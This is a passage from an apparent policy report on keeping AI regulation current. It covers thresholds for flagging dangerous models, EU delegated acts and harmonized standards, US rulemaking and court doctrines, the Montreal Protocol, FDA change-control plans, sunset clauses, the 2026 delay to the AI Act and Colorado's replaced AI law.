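The low level is much better at catching dangerous models, but more than three-quarters of its alarms are false because harmless models are much more common. Developers would complain, with some reason, that the alarms were usually wrong.

Which level is better depends on the costs of false and missed alarms. If each false alarm costs $50 million in delays, the low level's 26 additional false alarms cost $1.3 billion. The low level also prevents three missed alarms, so it is worthwhile only if each of those would cause more than about $433 million in expected harm. That would be true if each missed model had an even chance of causing $1 billion in damage, but not if the chance were one in ten.

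If a quick retest cuts the cost of a false alarm to $10 million, the low level is worthwhile once a missed alarm would cause about $87 million in expected harm, so the one-in-ten model now justifies it. A lighter first duty has the same effect. Some false alarms would continue after release, though. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. A regulator that counted only the delay before release would set the level too low.

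## Leaving technical detail to agencies and standards bodies

After a law takes effect, someone has to set and adjust thresholds and replace outdated tests. Legislatures seldom do this themselves. They set the law's aims and limits and give another body the power to write and update the details. In the United States, that body is usually a federal agency. In the EU, it is usually the European Commission, which relies on private standards organizations for many technical methods.

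An AI law might require developers to protect dangerous models from theft, and might set the maximum fine for failing to do so. An agency would decide which models count as dangerous and how much protection is enough, and revise both as thieves' methods improved. Delegating these decisions helps with the pacing problem only if the agency works faster than the legislature, which agencies do not always do.

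### EU delegated acts

The Commission can change parts of some EU laws through a delegated act. Schrepel explains that a delegated act may supplement or amend a law's non-essential elements, while an implementing act can only set uniform conditions for applying the law. The Commission used an implementing act in March 2025 to set up its scientific panel on general-purpose models, but changing the computation threshold requires a delegated act.

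The AI Act grants this power for five years from August 2024 and renews it automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. For each act, the Commission prepares a draft, consults experts chosen by the member states and usually invites public feedback for four weeks. Once it has adopted the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the Commission publishes the act, which normally takes effect 20 days later.

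The EU took 30 months to bring in rules on how researchers can get access to online platforms' data. The rules are in a delegated act under the Digital Services Act. The Commission asked for evidence in April 2023, published a draft in October 2024 and adopted the act in July 2025, and the act took effect that October. Parliament and the Council accounted for only about three of those months. The Commission spent most of the rest preparing the text.

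The right to object gives elected politicians some control. Parliament used it in September 2016 to reject a delegated act on how banks and insurers must describe the risks of investment products. The Commission adopted a corrected version in March 2017, and the EU postponed the underlying law by a year.

Delegated acts can't change a law's basic design. The Commission may add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list, but only within the eight areas already on it. It could add a new kind of hiring software but not a ninth area, such as stock trading. Schrepel points out that the Commission also can't change the definition of an AI system. This may become a problem if technology changes faster than legislators can amend the Act.

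### US notice and comment

A US agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists the official time limits for a significant AI rule. The White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review the proposal. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the rule is complex. After the agency answers the comments and revises the rule, the budget office may take another 90 days. With a 60-day comment period, these steps take up to 240 days, not counting research and drafting.

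An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The approval steps that Mark and Scher list add up to 268 days, though an agency can complete some of them while writing the rule.

Rules take much longer than the official limits suggest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one to nearly 14 years. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. Agencies spend much of this time gathering evidence, because a court can cancel a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence.

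The Commerce Department took 11 months to propose a rule for the reporting that President Biden's 2023 order required of AI developers. It issued the proposal in September 2024 and had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

| | EU delegated act | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on the draft | Usually 4 weeks | 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 |
| Central review | Within the Commission | Up to 90 days for the proposal and 90 for the final rule |
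| Legislature's check | Parliament or the Council can block the act within 3 to 6 months | Congress can overturn the rule afterward, but the president can veto this |
| Measured total | 30 months for the data-access rules | About 4 years on average for 16 rules |

The two totals are not strictly comparable, because one comes from a single act and the other from a small sample. But to keep up with models that change every few months, an agency using either procedure would have to begin work well before it needed the rule.

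### Standards for high-risk AI in the EU

The AI Act states many of its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. A system must be appropriately accurate, for example, and people must be able to oversee it. The EU relies on harmonized standards for the details, such as how to measure accuracy. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations made up of national standards bodies. Experts draft the standards by consensus. The Commission checks each one against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Any provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985.

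The AI standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the first standard, EN 18286, began to count toward compliance on October 14, 2026, 41 months after the request. It covers quality management, or how a provider organizes and documents its work. The other standards were still in development that month.

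The drafting committee, JTC 21, received its first request a year before legislators adopted the Act, and the European Commission had to replace that request in 2025. The committee also couldn't simply reuse existing standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, because the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, the Commission had also reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

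In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups of experts finish the late drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip its final vote if it had won enough support during public comment. This probably saved months but gave other participants less chance to object to late changes. A year later, the Commission proposed wider reforms to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more say, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

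In June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to amendments to the law, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Partly because standards were missing, the amendments moved the start of the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself more time. That criticism is fair, since a later date doesn't improve the rules, but enforcing them on schedule would have meant punishing companies under general wording that nobody had yet translated into tests.

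The postponement also means that a private committee's slow progress helped delay a law that elected legislators had passed. As a backup, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but was prepared to reconsider if a finished standard turned out to be inadequate. A better-designed law would require the regulator to publish its own specifications once the standards were, say, six months late. The regulator would need enough experts to do this. In early 2026 the Commission had seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen had taken part in the 2025 review.

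### Who writes the standards?

Companies have the most technical knowledge and the most to gain from easy requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that big technology companies dominated JTC 21. It also objected that the committee did not publish its minutes or reveal whom its members represented. By the group's own count that January, about 55% of the members worked for companies or consultancies.

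The Commission responded by citing a survey by one of JTC 21's own task groups, in which academics, public authorities, civil society and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ mainly because consultants were classified differently. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that companies should play a central part because they have the expertise and will use the standards.

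The European Commission (2025) at first told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced. It later acknowledged to the European Ombudsman that it must monitor the drafting closely and check the result, as the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016. The Ombudsman's decision of November 25, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review meaningful, but urged the Commission to press for more openness.

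The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 and the problems found in the 2025 drafts support the Ombudsman's view that this review is more than a formality. Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard after publication. These checks work better against a standard that falls short of the law than against one that meets it in the way most convenient for the largest companies. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would help outsiders notice the second kind. Consumer groups can also help draft standards. ANEC, for example, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

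### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU added detail to its rules on general-purpose models through a code of practice, which was faster than waiting for standards. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The experts started in September 2024 and finished on July 10, 2025, about two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the rules began to apply. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

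The experts could work this quickly because they did not need consensus. They collected comments on several drafts and then decided the wording themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code is voluntary, and providers can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. But unlike a harmonized standard, it does not give them a presumption of conformity, so they have less legal certainty. The code's wording also leaves a lot open to interpretation. One commitment requires providers to decide who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted that commitment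 and provided a checklist for implementing it.

The code also led to a dispute about capture. Campaign groups accused developers of using their separate workshops with the drafters to weaken the text. Companies have bargaining power because a voluntary code needs them to sign it. The AI Act limits that power by letting the Commission write common rules in an implementing act if it considers the code inadequate.

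### What US courts allow

In the United States, an agency can follow every required procedure and still lose in court because Congress did not give it the necessary power, or gave it more than the Constitution allows.

For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's reasoning may still persuade them. This makes it riskier for an agency to apply an old statute to a new AI product, because it has to convince the court that its reading is the best one.

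Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine against a 2015 plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The plan never took effect, but the industry met the plan's 2030 emissions target by 2019, mostly because gas and renewable power had become cheaper. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a system for approving AI models would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to run one.

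Finally, Congress may not hand over its power to make laws. Since 1928, courts have asked whether a statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935. One of them let trade associations write codes of "fair competition", which became binding once the president approved them.

The Court applied the test generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecom companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, based on forecasts from the private company that runs the fund. If the FCC does nothing within 14 days, the proposed rate takes effect. The challengers argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, which had passed it on to the private company.

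The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. It reasoned that Congress had described what the fund was for and let the FCC raise only what was "sufficient" for that purpose. The private company advised the FCC, which made the final decision.

A US regulator can therefore revise a number every three months with help from a private body, which is much faster than ordinary rulemaking. But calculating a contribution rate from a budget is a narrower task than deciding which AI models a company may release. A court might want Congress to give more guidance for a power that broad.

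### Wording a statute to survive a challenge

Congress could reduce these risks with a clause such as this one:

> The agency shall define "frontier model" by rule and revise the definition at least once a year. It may delay the release of a frontier model, including the publication of its weights, as far as necessary to prevent mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. It shall consider test results, reported incidents and the cost of compliance.

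The first sentence expressly gives the agency the job of defining the term. *Loper Bright* still allows this, and a court would check only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. The second sentence addresses the major questions doctrine by naming the most controversial power, and it limits that power to a stated purpose. That purpose and the factors in the third sentence should together count as an intelligible principle. A testing company or standards body could recommend a definition, but the agency would have to decide. The statute should also contain an initial definition that would apply again if a court struck down the agency's version.

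No wording is certain to survive, and wording doesn't make the agency any faster. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from parts of the usual procedure, including the budget office's review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. But procedure is also a safeguard. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that judges often know too little to tell whether an expert agency's decision is correct. They can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. Public comment also adds information the agency may lack.

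A reasonable compromise would drop the two budget office reviews and the paperwork approval but keep a 30-day comment period and the duty to give reasons. Developers would also need some predictability. Schrepel warns that rules officials can change at will threaten legal certainty and invite arbitrary enforcement. Congress could set one date each year for changes and require 90 days' notice.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

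Governments have accepted faster changes in at least one treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every member six months after official notification, without new ratification. Members try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialized countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

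At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members used both methods. They adjusted the treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000, instead of only halving their use, and the change took effect in March 1991. They also passed an amendment covering additional chemicals, which took effect only in August 1992. In 1992 another adjustment moved the CFC deadline for industrialized countries from 2000 to 1996.

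The members could tighten the limits quickly because a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and some of those companies expected to sell the replacements. Expert panels regularly reported on what was technically possible. The treaty restricted trade with nonmembers, so countries could not easily gain by staying out, and from 1991 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, later traced much of it to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again.

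US law leaves the final step to a domestic agency. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals if the Montreal Protocol's schedule becomes stricter. This provision matters because US courts may not enforce decisions by the treaty's members directly. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a different kind of decision by the members, partly because treating it as binding would raise doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body.

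AI shares some of these conditions. Few companies can train the largest models, and they depend on a small number of chip makers. A treaty could limit training computation and let its members lower the limit by adjustment. But the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year, whereas the damage done by a ton of a given CFC stays the same. Inspectors also can't detect a secret training run by sampling the air, as they can with CFC emissions. And AI companies have no safer substitute that they would be equally happy to sell.

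Adjustments cannot cover a new kind of product either. Manufacturers replaced ozone-destroying chemicals partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. To limit hydrofluorocarbons, the members needed another amendment, which they agreed on in 2016 and the United States ratified only in 2022. A treaty on training computation would have a similar gap if developers improved their models through longer reasoning instead of more training.

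### Advance approval of changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. Normally, a company needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For many devices, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. That is a long time for AI software that the company could retrain every month. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the company make the changes in the plan without applying again.

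In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for three things in a plan: a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. In its plan, the company says it will retrain the software on pictures from new cameras and test each version on 3,000 pictures not used in training. Under the plan, it may release a version that detects at least 90% of diseased eyes and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy ones. The company also explains how it will check that the software doesn't get worse for particular groups of patients.

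The company can immediately release a new version that detects 92% and wrongly flags 8%, but not one that detects only 88%. If the company wants the software to look for glaucoma as well, it needs new permission.

With a plan in place, the company knows in advance what it may change, and the FDA examines the test method once instead of examining every new version. This works because the software has one purpose and specialists can establish the right answer for each picture. Companies also have a reason to propose a strict plan, because they can't sell the device without the FDA's permission. There is little evidence so far on whether they follow the plans carefully after approval.

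The FDA still needs people who can judge a plan. Device companies pay fees that help fund its reviewers, which gives it more expertise but makes it partly dependent on the industry it regulates. Despite this funding, the FDA dismissed employees in February 2025, including reviewers of AI devices, and within days asked many of the device reviewers to come back.

The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in the original one. This suits an exam-grading system, for example, because the provider can compare each new version's grades with those given by teachers.

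General-purpose models meet fewer of the conditions because they have no single purpose and developers can't list in advance what a much larger model will be able to do. In most places they also don't need a regulator's approval before release, so there is nothing to attach a plan to. A government that introduced an approval requirement could still accept plans for routine updates, such as retraining an approved model to refuse more hacking requests. The plan could require the developer to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities and to apply for approval again if any score rose above an agreed level.

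## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Officials who can update a law's details usually can't repeal the law, even when it no longer makes sense. Legislators can, but they tend to leave old laws alone. Sunset clauses and review clauses make legislators reconsider them. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires someone to reassess the rule on a schedule but leaves it in force in the meantime.

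Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews differ mainly in what happens when legislators do nothing. If a law on AI tutors expires at the end of 2030, for example, and the legislature doesn't renew it in time, companies can ignore it from January, even if it was working well. With a review clause, officials would publish a report, but companies would have to keep complying until the legislature acted, even if the report had found the law useless.

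Some clauses set an end date but renew by default, so they are not true sunset clauses. The European Commission's five-year powers to update the AI Act, for example, continue if Parliament and the Council do nothing.

### The case for temporary rules

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislators should normally prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognized risk. Legislators know least about the risk when they first act, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned since. A temporary law can also be easier to pass because its opponents concede less, although its supporters then have to win the argument again at each renewal.

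In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), law professor Sofia Ranchordás answers the objection that temporary laws create uncertainty. She argues that companies can plan around an end date if they know the date and the renewal criteria in advance. She also discusses experimental laws, which apply to only some people or places for a limited time so that legislators can compare results. Such comparisons would be difficult for the most advanced AI models, because too few companies develop them to form a comparison group.

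Dickinson and Frazier (2025) write in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a sunset clause shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the rule. They doubt that legislators will use such clauses well, because that requires paying for evaluations and explaining changes that look like backtracking.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, would often prefer no new rule at all. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where a company that can postpone an investment benefits because it can decide later with better information. A government that delays regulation keeps a similar option. Rinehart adds that waiting leaves a smaller gap than people assume, because consumer protection, product recalls and other existing law already apply to AI.

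### A two-year example

A hypothetical rule costs companies 10 a year. It has a 50% chance of preventing harm worth 30 a year, and otherwise it prevents none. Everyone learns which is true at the end of the first year, and the technology disappears after the second.

A permanent rule prevents an average of 15 in harm each year and costs 10 a year, so it is worth 10 over the two years. If legislators wait, they gain nothing in the first year and adopt the rule in the second only if it works. They then have an even chance of gaining 20, so waiting is also worth 10. A one-year rule that legislators renew only if it works is worth 5 in the first year and 10 in the second, for a total of 15.

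| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One-year rule, renewed only if useful | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The temporary rule does best because it protects people in the first year and still lets legislators change their minds. This weakens Rinehart's argument, since legislators can keep that option without forgoing regulation. But the example leaves out companies' one-time cost of starting to comply. If that cost were 12, the temporary rule would be worth 3, the permanent rule −2 and waiting 4. Waiting therefore makes most sense for rules that require expensive new systems.

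Legislators may also fail to renew a useful rule. If this happens with probability *q*, the temporary rule is worth 15 − 10*q*. The permanent rule is worth 10, so it is better when *q* is above 0.5.

A review clause avoids this risk but depends on legislators to repeal useless rules. If they do so with probability *r*, a permanent rule with a review is worth 10 + 5*r*. If legislators let one useful rule in five lapse, the sunset clause is worth 13. A review clause matches that only if legislators repeal at least 60% of useless rules after review.

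The case for a sunset clause also depends on how much harm the rule prevents. If a useful rule prevented harm worth 110 a year, the permanent rule would be worth 90, the temporary one 95 − 50*q*, and waiting 50. The temporary rule would then be worse than the permanent one if legislators failed to renew more than 10% of useful rules. The risk of an accidental lapse is much harder to justify for a rule against catastrophic harm than for one about paperwork.

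Above all, the example assumes that evidence arrives in time. If nobody knows after a year whether the rule works, the temporary rule is worth 10 if it is renewed, the same as the permanent one, and only 5 if it lapses.

Good evidence may also be hard to recognize. When a security rule works, there are no thefts to count, so a reviewer might conclude that nobody needed it. The costs can be just as hard to see because, as Schrepel points out, regulators cannot observe products that companies never built. He suggests asking entrepreneurs about projects they abandoned and comparing countries with stricter and looser rules. Finally, the example assumes that legislators learn as much by waiting as by regulating, but a rule that requires developers to report incidents gives them evidence they would not get by waiting.

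### Sunset reviews in US states

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which set end dates for dozens of state agencies. Before each date, officials had to review the agency and legislators had to vote to keep it. Thirty-six states had such laws by the early 1980s.

The early results were modest. Colorado spent about $212,000 reviewing 13 agencies in its first round and ended three, whose combined budgets were less than $7,000 a year. Common Cause, which had campaigned for sunset laws, reported in 1982 that states had ended nearly one in five of the roughly 1,500 agencies they had reviewed and changed another third, so the reviews reformed more agencies than they abolished. Many of the abolished agencies were small licensing boards. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much work.

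Texas kept its system and has a permanent commission with its own staff to run it. By the commission's count, the state has abolished about 90 agencies since 1977, but it moved the work of more than half of them to other agencies. The commission estimates the savings and extra revenue at about $1 billion, many times the cost of the reviews.

Texas also shows how politicians can use an agency's expiry date to bargain over matters unrelated to its performance. In 2017 the lieutenant governor held up a bill to extend the Texas Medical Board and four other licensing bodies because he wanted a special session on property taxes and on which restrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators extended the boards.

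Texas normally reviews each agency every 12 years. That may be often enough for a medical board, but developers could release a dozen generations of models between reviews of an AI law.

### Renewals in Congress

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped state and local governments from introducing new taxes on internet access. Congress meant the ban to last three years, but extended it repeatedly, twice after letting it lapse, and made it permanent in 2016.

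The renewals helped the law keep up with technology. In 1998 most people reached the internet by dial-up, and the law did not exempt the underlying telecommunications service from tax. As phone companies began selling broadband, some states taxed it as telecommunications while leaving cable internet untaxed. Congress addressed this when it renewed the law in 2004, and it revised the definition of internet access again in 2007. The expiry dates forced Congress to revisit the law, though each renewal also gave companies another chance to lobby.

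Repeated votes are much less useful when legislators lack the relevant facts. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain business records for security investigations with approval from a secret court. Congress renewed it several times, including for four years in 2011. Most Americans learned only in 2013, from leaked documents, that the government was using it to collect records of their phone calls in bulk. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended bulk collection. AI developers likewise hold much of the evidence about their models, so a renewal vote may be of little use unless the law also requires developers to disclose it.

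Federal reviews without an expiry date have a mixed record, according to Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*. From 2001 to 2006, nine agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations and changed few of them. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they had revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier infers from this that many statutes need correcting too. But the agencies may have reviewed mainly rules they already wanted to change, and clarifying a sentence is a much smaller step than admitting that a rule failed.

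### Reviews in EU digital law

The EU relies mainly on review clauses. Schrepel examined eight digital technology laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. He assessed each against 14 criteria covering how regulators monitor a law's effects, what prompts a change, who can make it and how institutions learn from experience.

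Nearly all the laws require a review every three to five years. The Digital Markets Act requires one every three years, for example, and the Cyber Resilience Act every four, starting in 2030. The Data Act requires only one review, by 2028. The AI Act requires the most frequent reviews, because the Commission must reassess the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year. It must review most of the rest of the Act every four years.

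Schrepel found almost no continuous monitoring. Only the Digital Services Act comes close, by giving regulators direct electronic access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Under the AI Act, officials learn about problems mainly from reports that companies send afterward. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production, specify in detail what to measure to judge whether the law works. The AI Act's criteria include how many small companies enter the market and how far technical standards have progressed.

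In all eight laws, the Commission alone can start a formal revision. Schrepel would also let a group of member states with at least 35% of the EU's population demand a review. Reviewers would then have to propose specific changes or explain why none were needed. This would make inaction more awkward, but the old rule would still apply until someone changed it.

His survey measures what the laws provide for, not whether officials use those provisions. The AI Act scores well on several criteria, yet the Commission has not changed the Act's computation threshold despite a duty to keep it up to date. None of the 14 criteria covers whether any part of a law expires.

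### The 2026 delay to the AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, before the first of the Act's four-yearly reviews. The process began on November 19, 2025, when the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started once standards and other guidance were ready, or at final deadlines if they were not. Dickinson and Frazier call this kind of condition a sunrise clause. Parliament and the Council replaced the condition with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

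| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and exam grading | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Parliament approved the package on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (2026). It took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

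The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states that were slow to set up their own authorities. It says both problems made compliance more expensive than expected. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the law as part of a broader campaign to cut red tape and make European companies more competitive. The campaign also covers farming, cars and chemicals.

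Fixed dates tell companies when to be ready, and nobody can postpone the law further by finishing a standard late. But the dates match the final deadlines in the Commission's proposal, so companies get the longest delay even if the standards arrive early. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

The delay will also have a lasting effect because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Frequent updates will probably end many of these exemptions, but a company could also hold back improvements to keep its exemption.

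The EU did not move the review dates when it delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission must still report by August 2, 2028, on whether to add new areas to the high-risk list and how to improve supervision. By then, the rules for high-risk uses will have applied for only eight months, and the rules for products will start that same day. If the Commission meets the deadline, its first report will contain little evidence of how the high-risk rules work. The first general evaluation is due a year later.

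### Colorado's replaced AI law

In May 2024, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the first broad US state laws on AI, despite expressing reservations. The law required companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. It was due to take effect in February 2026.

Polis and other leaders called for changes almost immediately, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Legislators could not agree on a new text in 2025, so they postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. In October 2025, Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in March 2026.

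On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that followed the working group's proposal almost word for word. The 2024 law will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Colorado's new AI law drops the duty of reasonable care and focuses on documentation, on telling people when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, and on their rights in those cases. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

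The debate was mostly about cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and groups that feared high costs. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado.

Colorado waited, as Rinehart recommends, but learned little about how the law would work. No company had complied with it and no official had enforced it, so legislators relied on forecasts from the people it would affect when they rewrote it. A delay gives legislators better information only if somebody uses the time to gather it, for example by testing the requirements with a few volunteers.

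### Changes in technology and changes in politics

Legislators often say they are updating a law for new technology when they have other reasons. It helps to ask whether they would have made the same amendment if the technology had not changed.

| Change | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|
| Congress redefines internet access, 2004 and 2007 | Probably not; broadband had replaced dial-up |
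| EU bans AI systems for nonconsensual intimate images, 2026 | Probably not; the tools had become widespread |
| EU delays its high-risk rules, 2026 | Yes; the standards and authorities were late |
| Colorado replaces its AI law, 2026 | Probably; the objections were about cost and began in 2024 |

The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs is the best recent example of a response to technology, though politics determined its timing. Such software existed before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but image generators then made it far easier to use. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualized images of real women and children. Parliament and the Council were already considering the Commission's proposal, so they could add a ban to it. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, less than a year after the scandal, which is very fast for EU legislation.

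The amending regulation mentions both new technology and the AI Act's yearly review of prohibited practices. The scandal probably mattered more than the review, and the ban would almost certainly have taken longer if a bill had not already been under negotiation. A scheduled renewal creates a regular opportunity to amend the law, even when nothing has gone wrong.

Reopening a law regularly also helps people who want to weaken it. The EU package that added the ban also delayed the high-risk rules. Anyone who wants frequent technical updates therefore has to accept frequent political fights or limit which parts of the law come up for renewal.

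### Writing a sunset clause for an AI law

A law could make its basic duties permanent and let the technical details expire. For example, a duty to protect dangerous models from theft would stay, while a required form of documentation would end after three years unless legislators renewed it. If legislators let a detail lapse by accident, the duties that protect against the worst harms would still apply, though companies would have less guidance on how to meet them.

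The three years should start when companies have to comply, not when the legislature passes the law. In Colorado, a three-year term starting in May 2024 would have ended less than five months after the new law's start in January 2027. If evaluators must report six months before expiry, a three-year term gives them about two and a half years to collect data and gives legislators six months to read the results.

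Frazier warns that sunset clauses fail when they set no clear criteria for renewal or give evaluators too little support. He suggests using university researchers as independent evaluators. To evaluate AI laws, they would also need legal access to developers' incident reports and test results, which developers may resist sharing. Without that access, the researchers would depend on what developers chose to publish.

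The law could reduce the risk of losing a useful rule by extending it for one year if the evaluators find that it worked but the legislature has not voted by the deadline. In the two-year example, cutting the chance of a mistaken lapse from 40% to 20% would raise the temporary rule's value from 11 to 13. In the United States, a public agency should make the official finding, because courts have long let Congress attach consequences to facts that the executive branch determines. The law should allow only one extension, since legislators who can count on another have little reason to vote.

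## Interim orders and emergency powers

Even under a well-drafted law, an authority may need years to decide a case. Many authorities can act sooner by imposing an interim measure, a temporary order that prevents harm until the decision. Governments also have emergency powers that let officials restrict a product without bringing a case.

### Tests for acting before a decision

In an antitrust case, the European Commission can impose interim measures before it has fully proved a breach, if it finds a breach "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The EU courts recognized this power in 1980, but the Commission has seldom used it, partly because the test is hard to meet, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*.

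A US antitrust agency has to ask a judge for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. The FTC has a slightly easier test under Section 13(b), which requires judges to weigh the equities and the agency's chance of success but does not mention irreparable harm.

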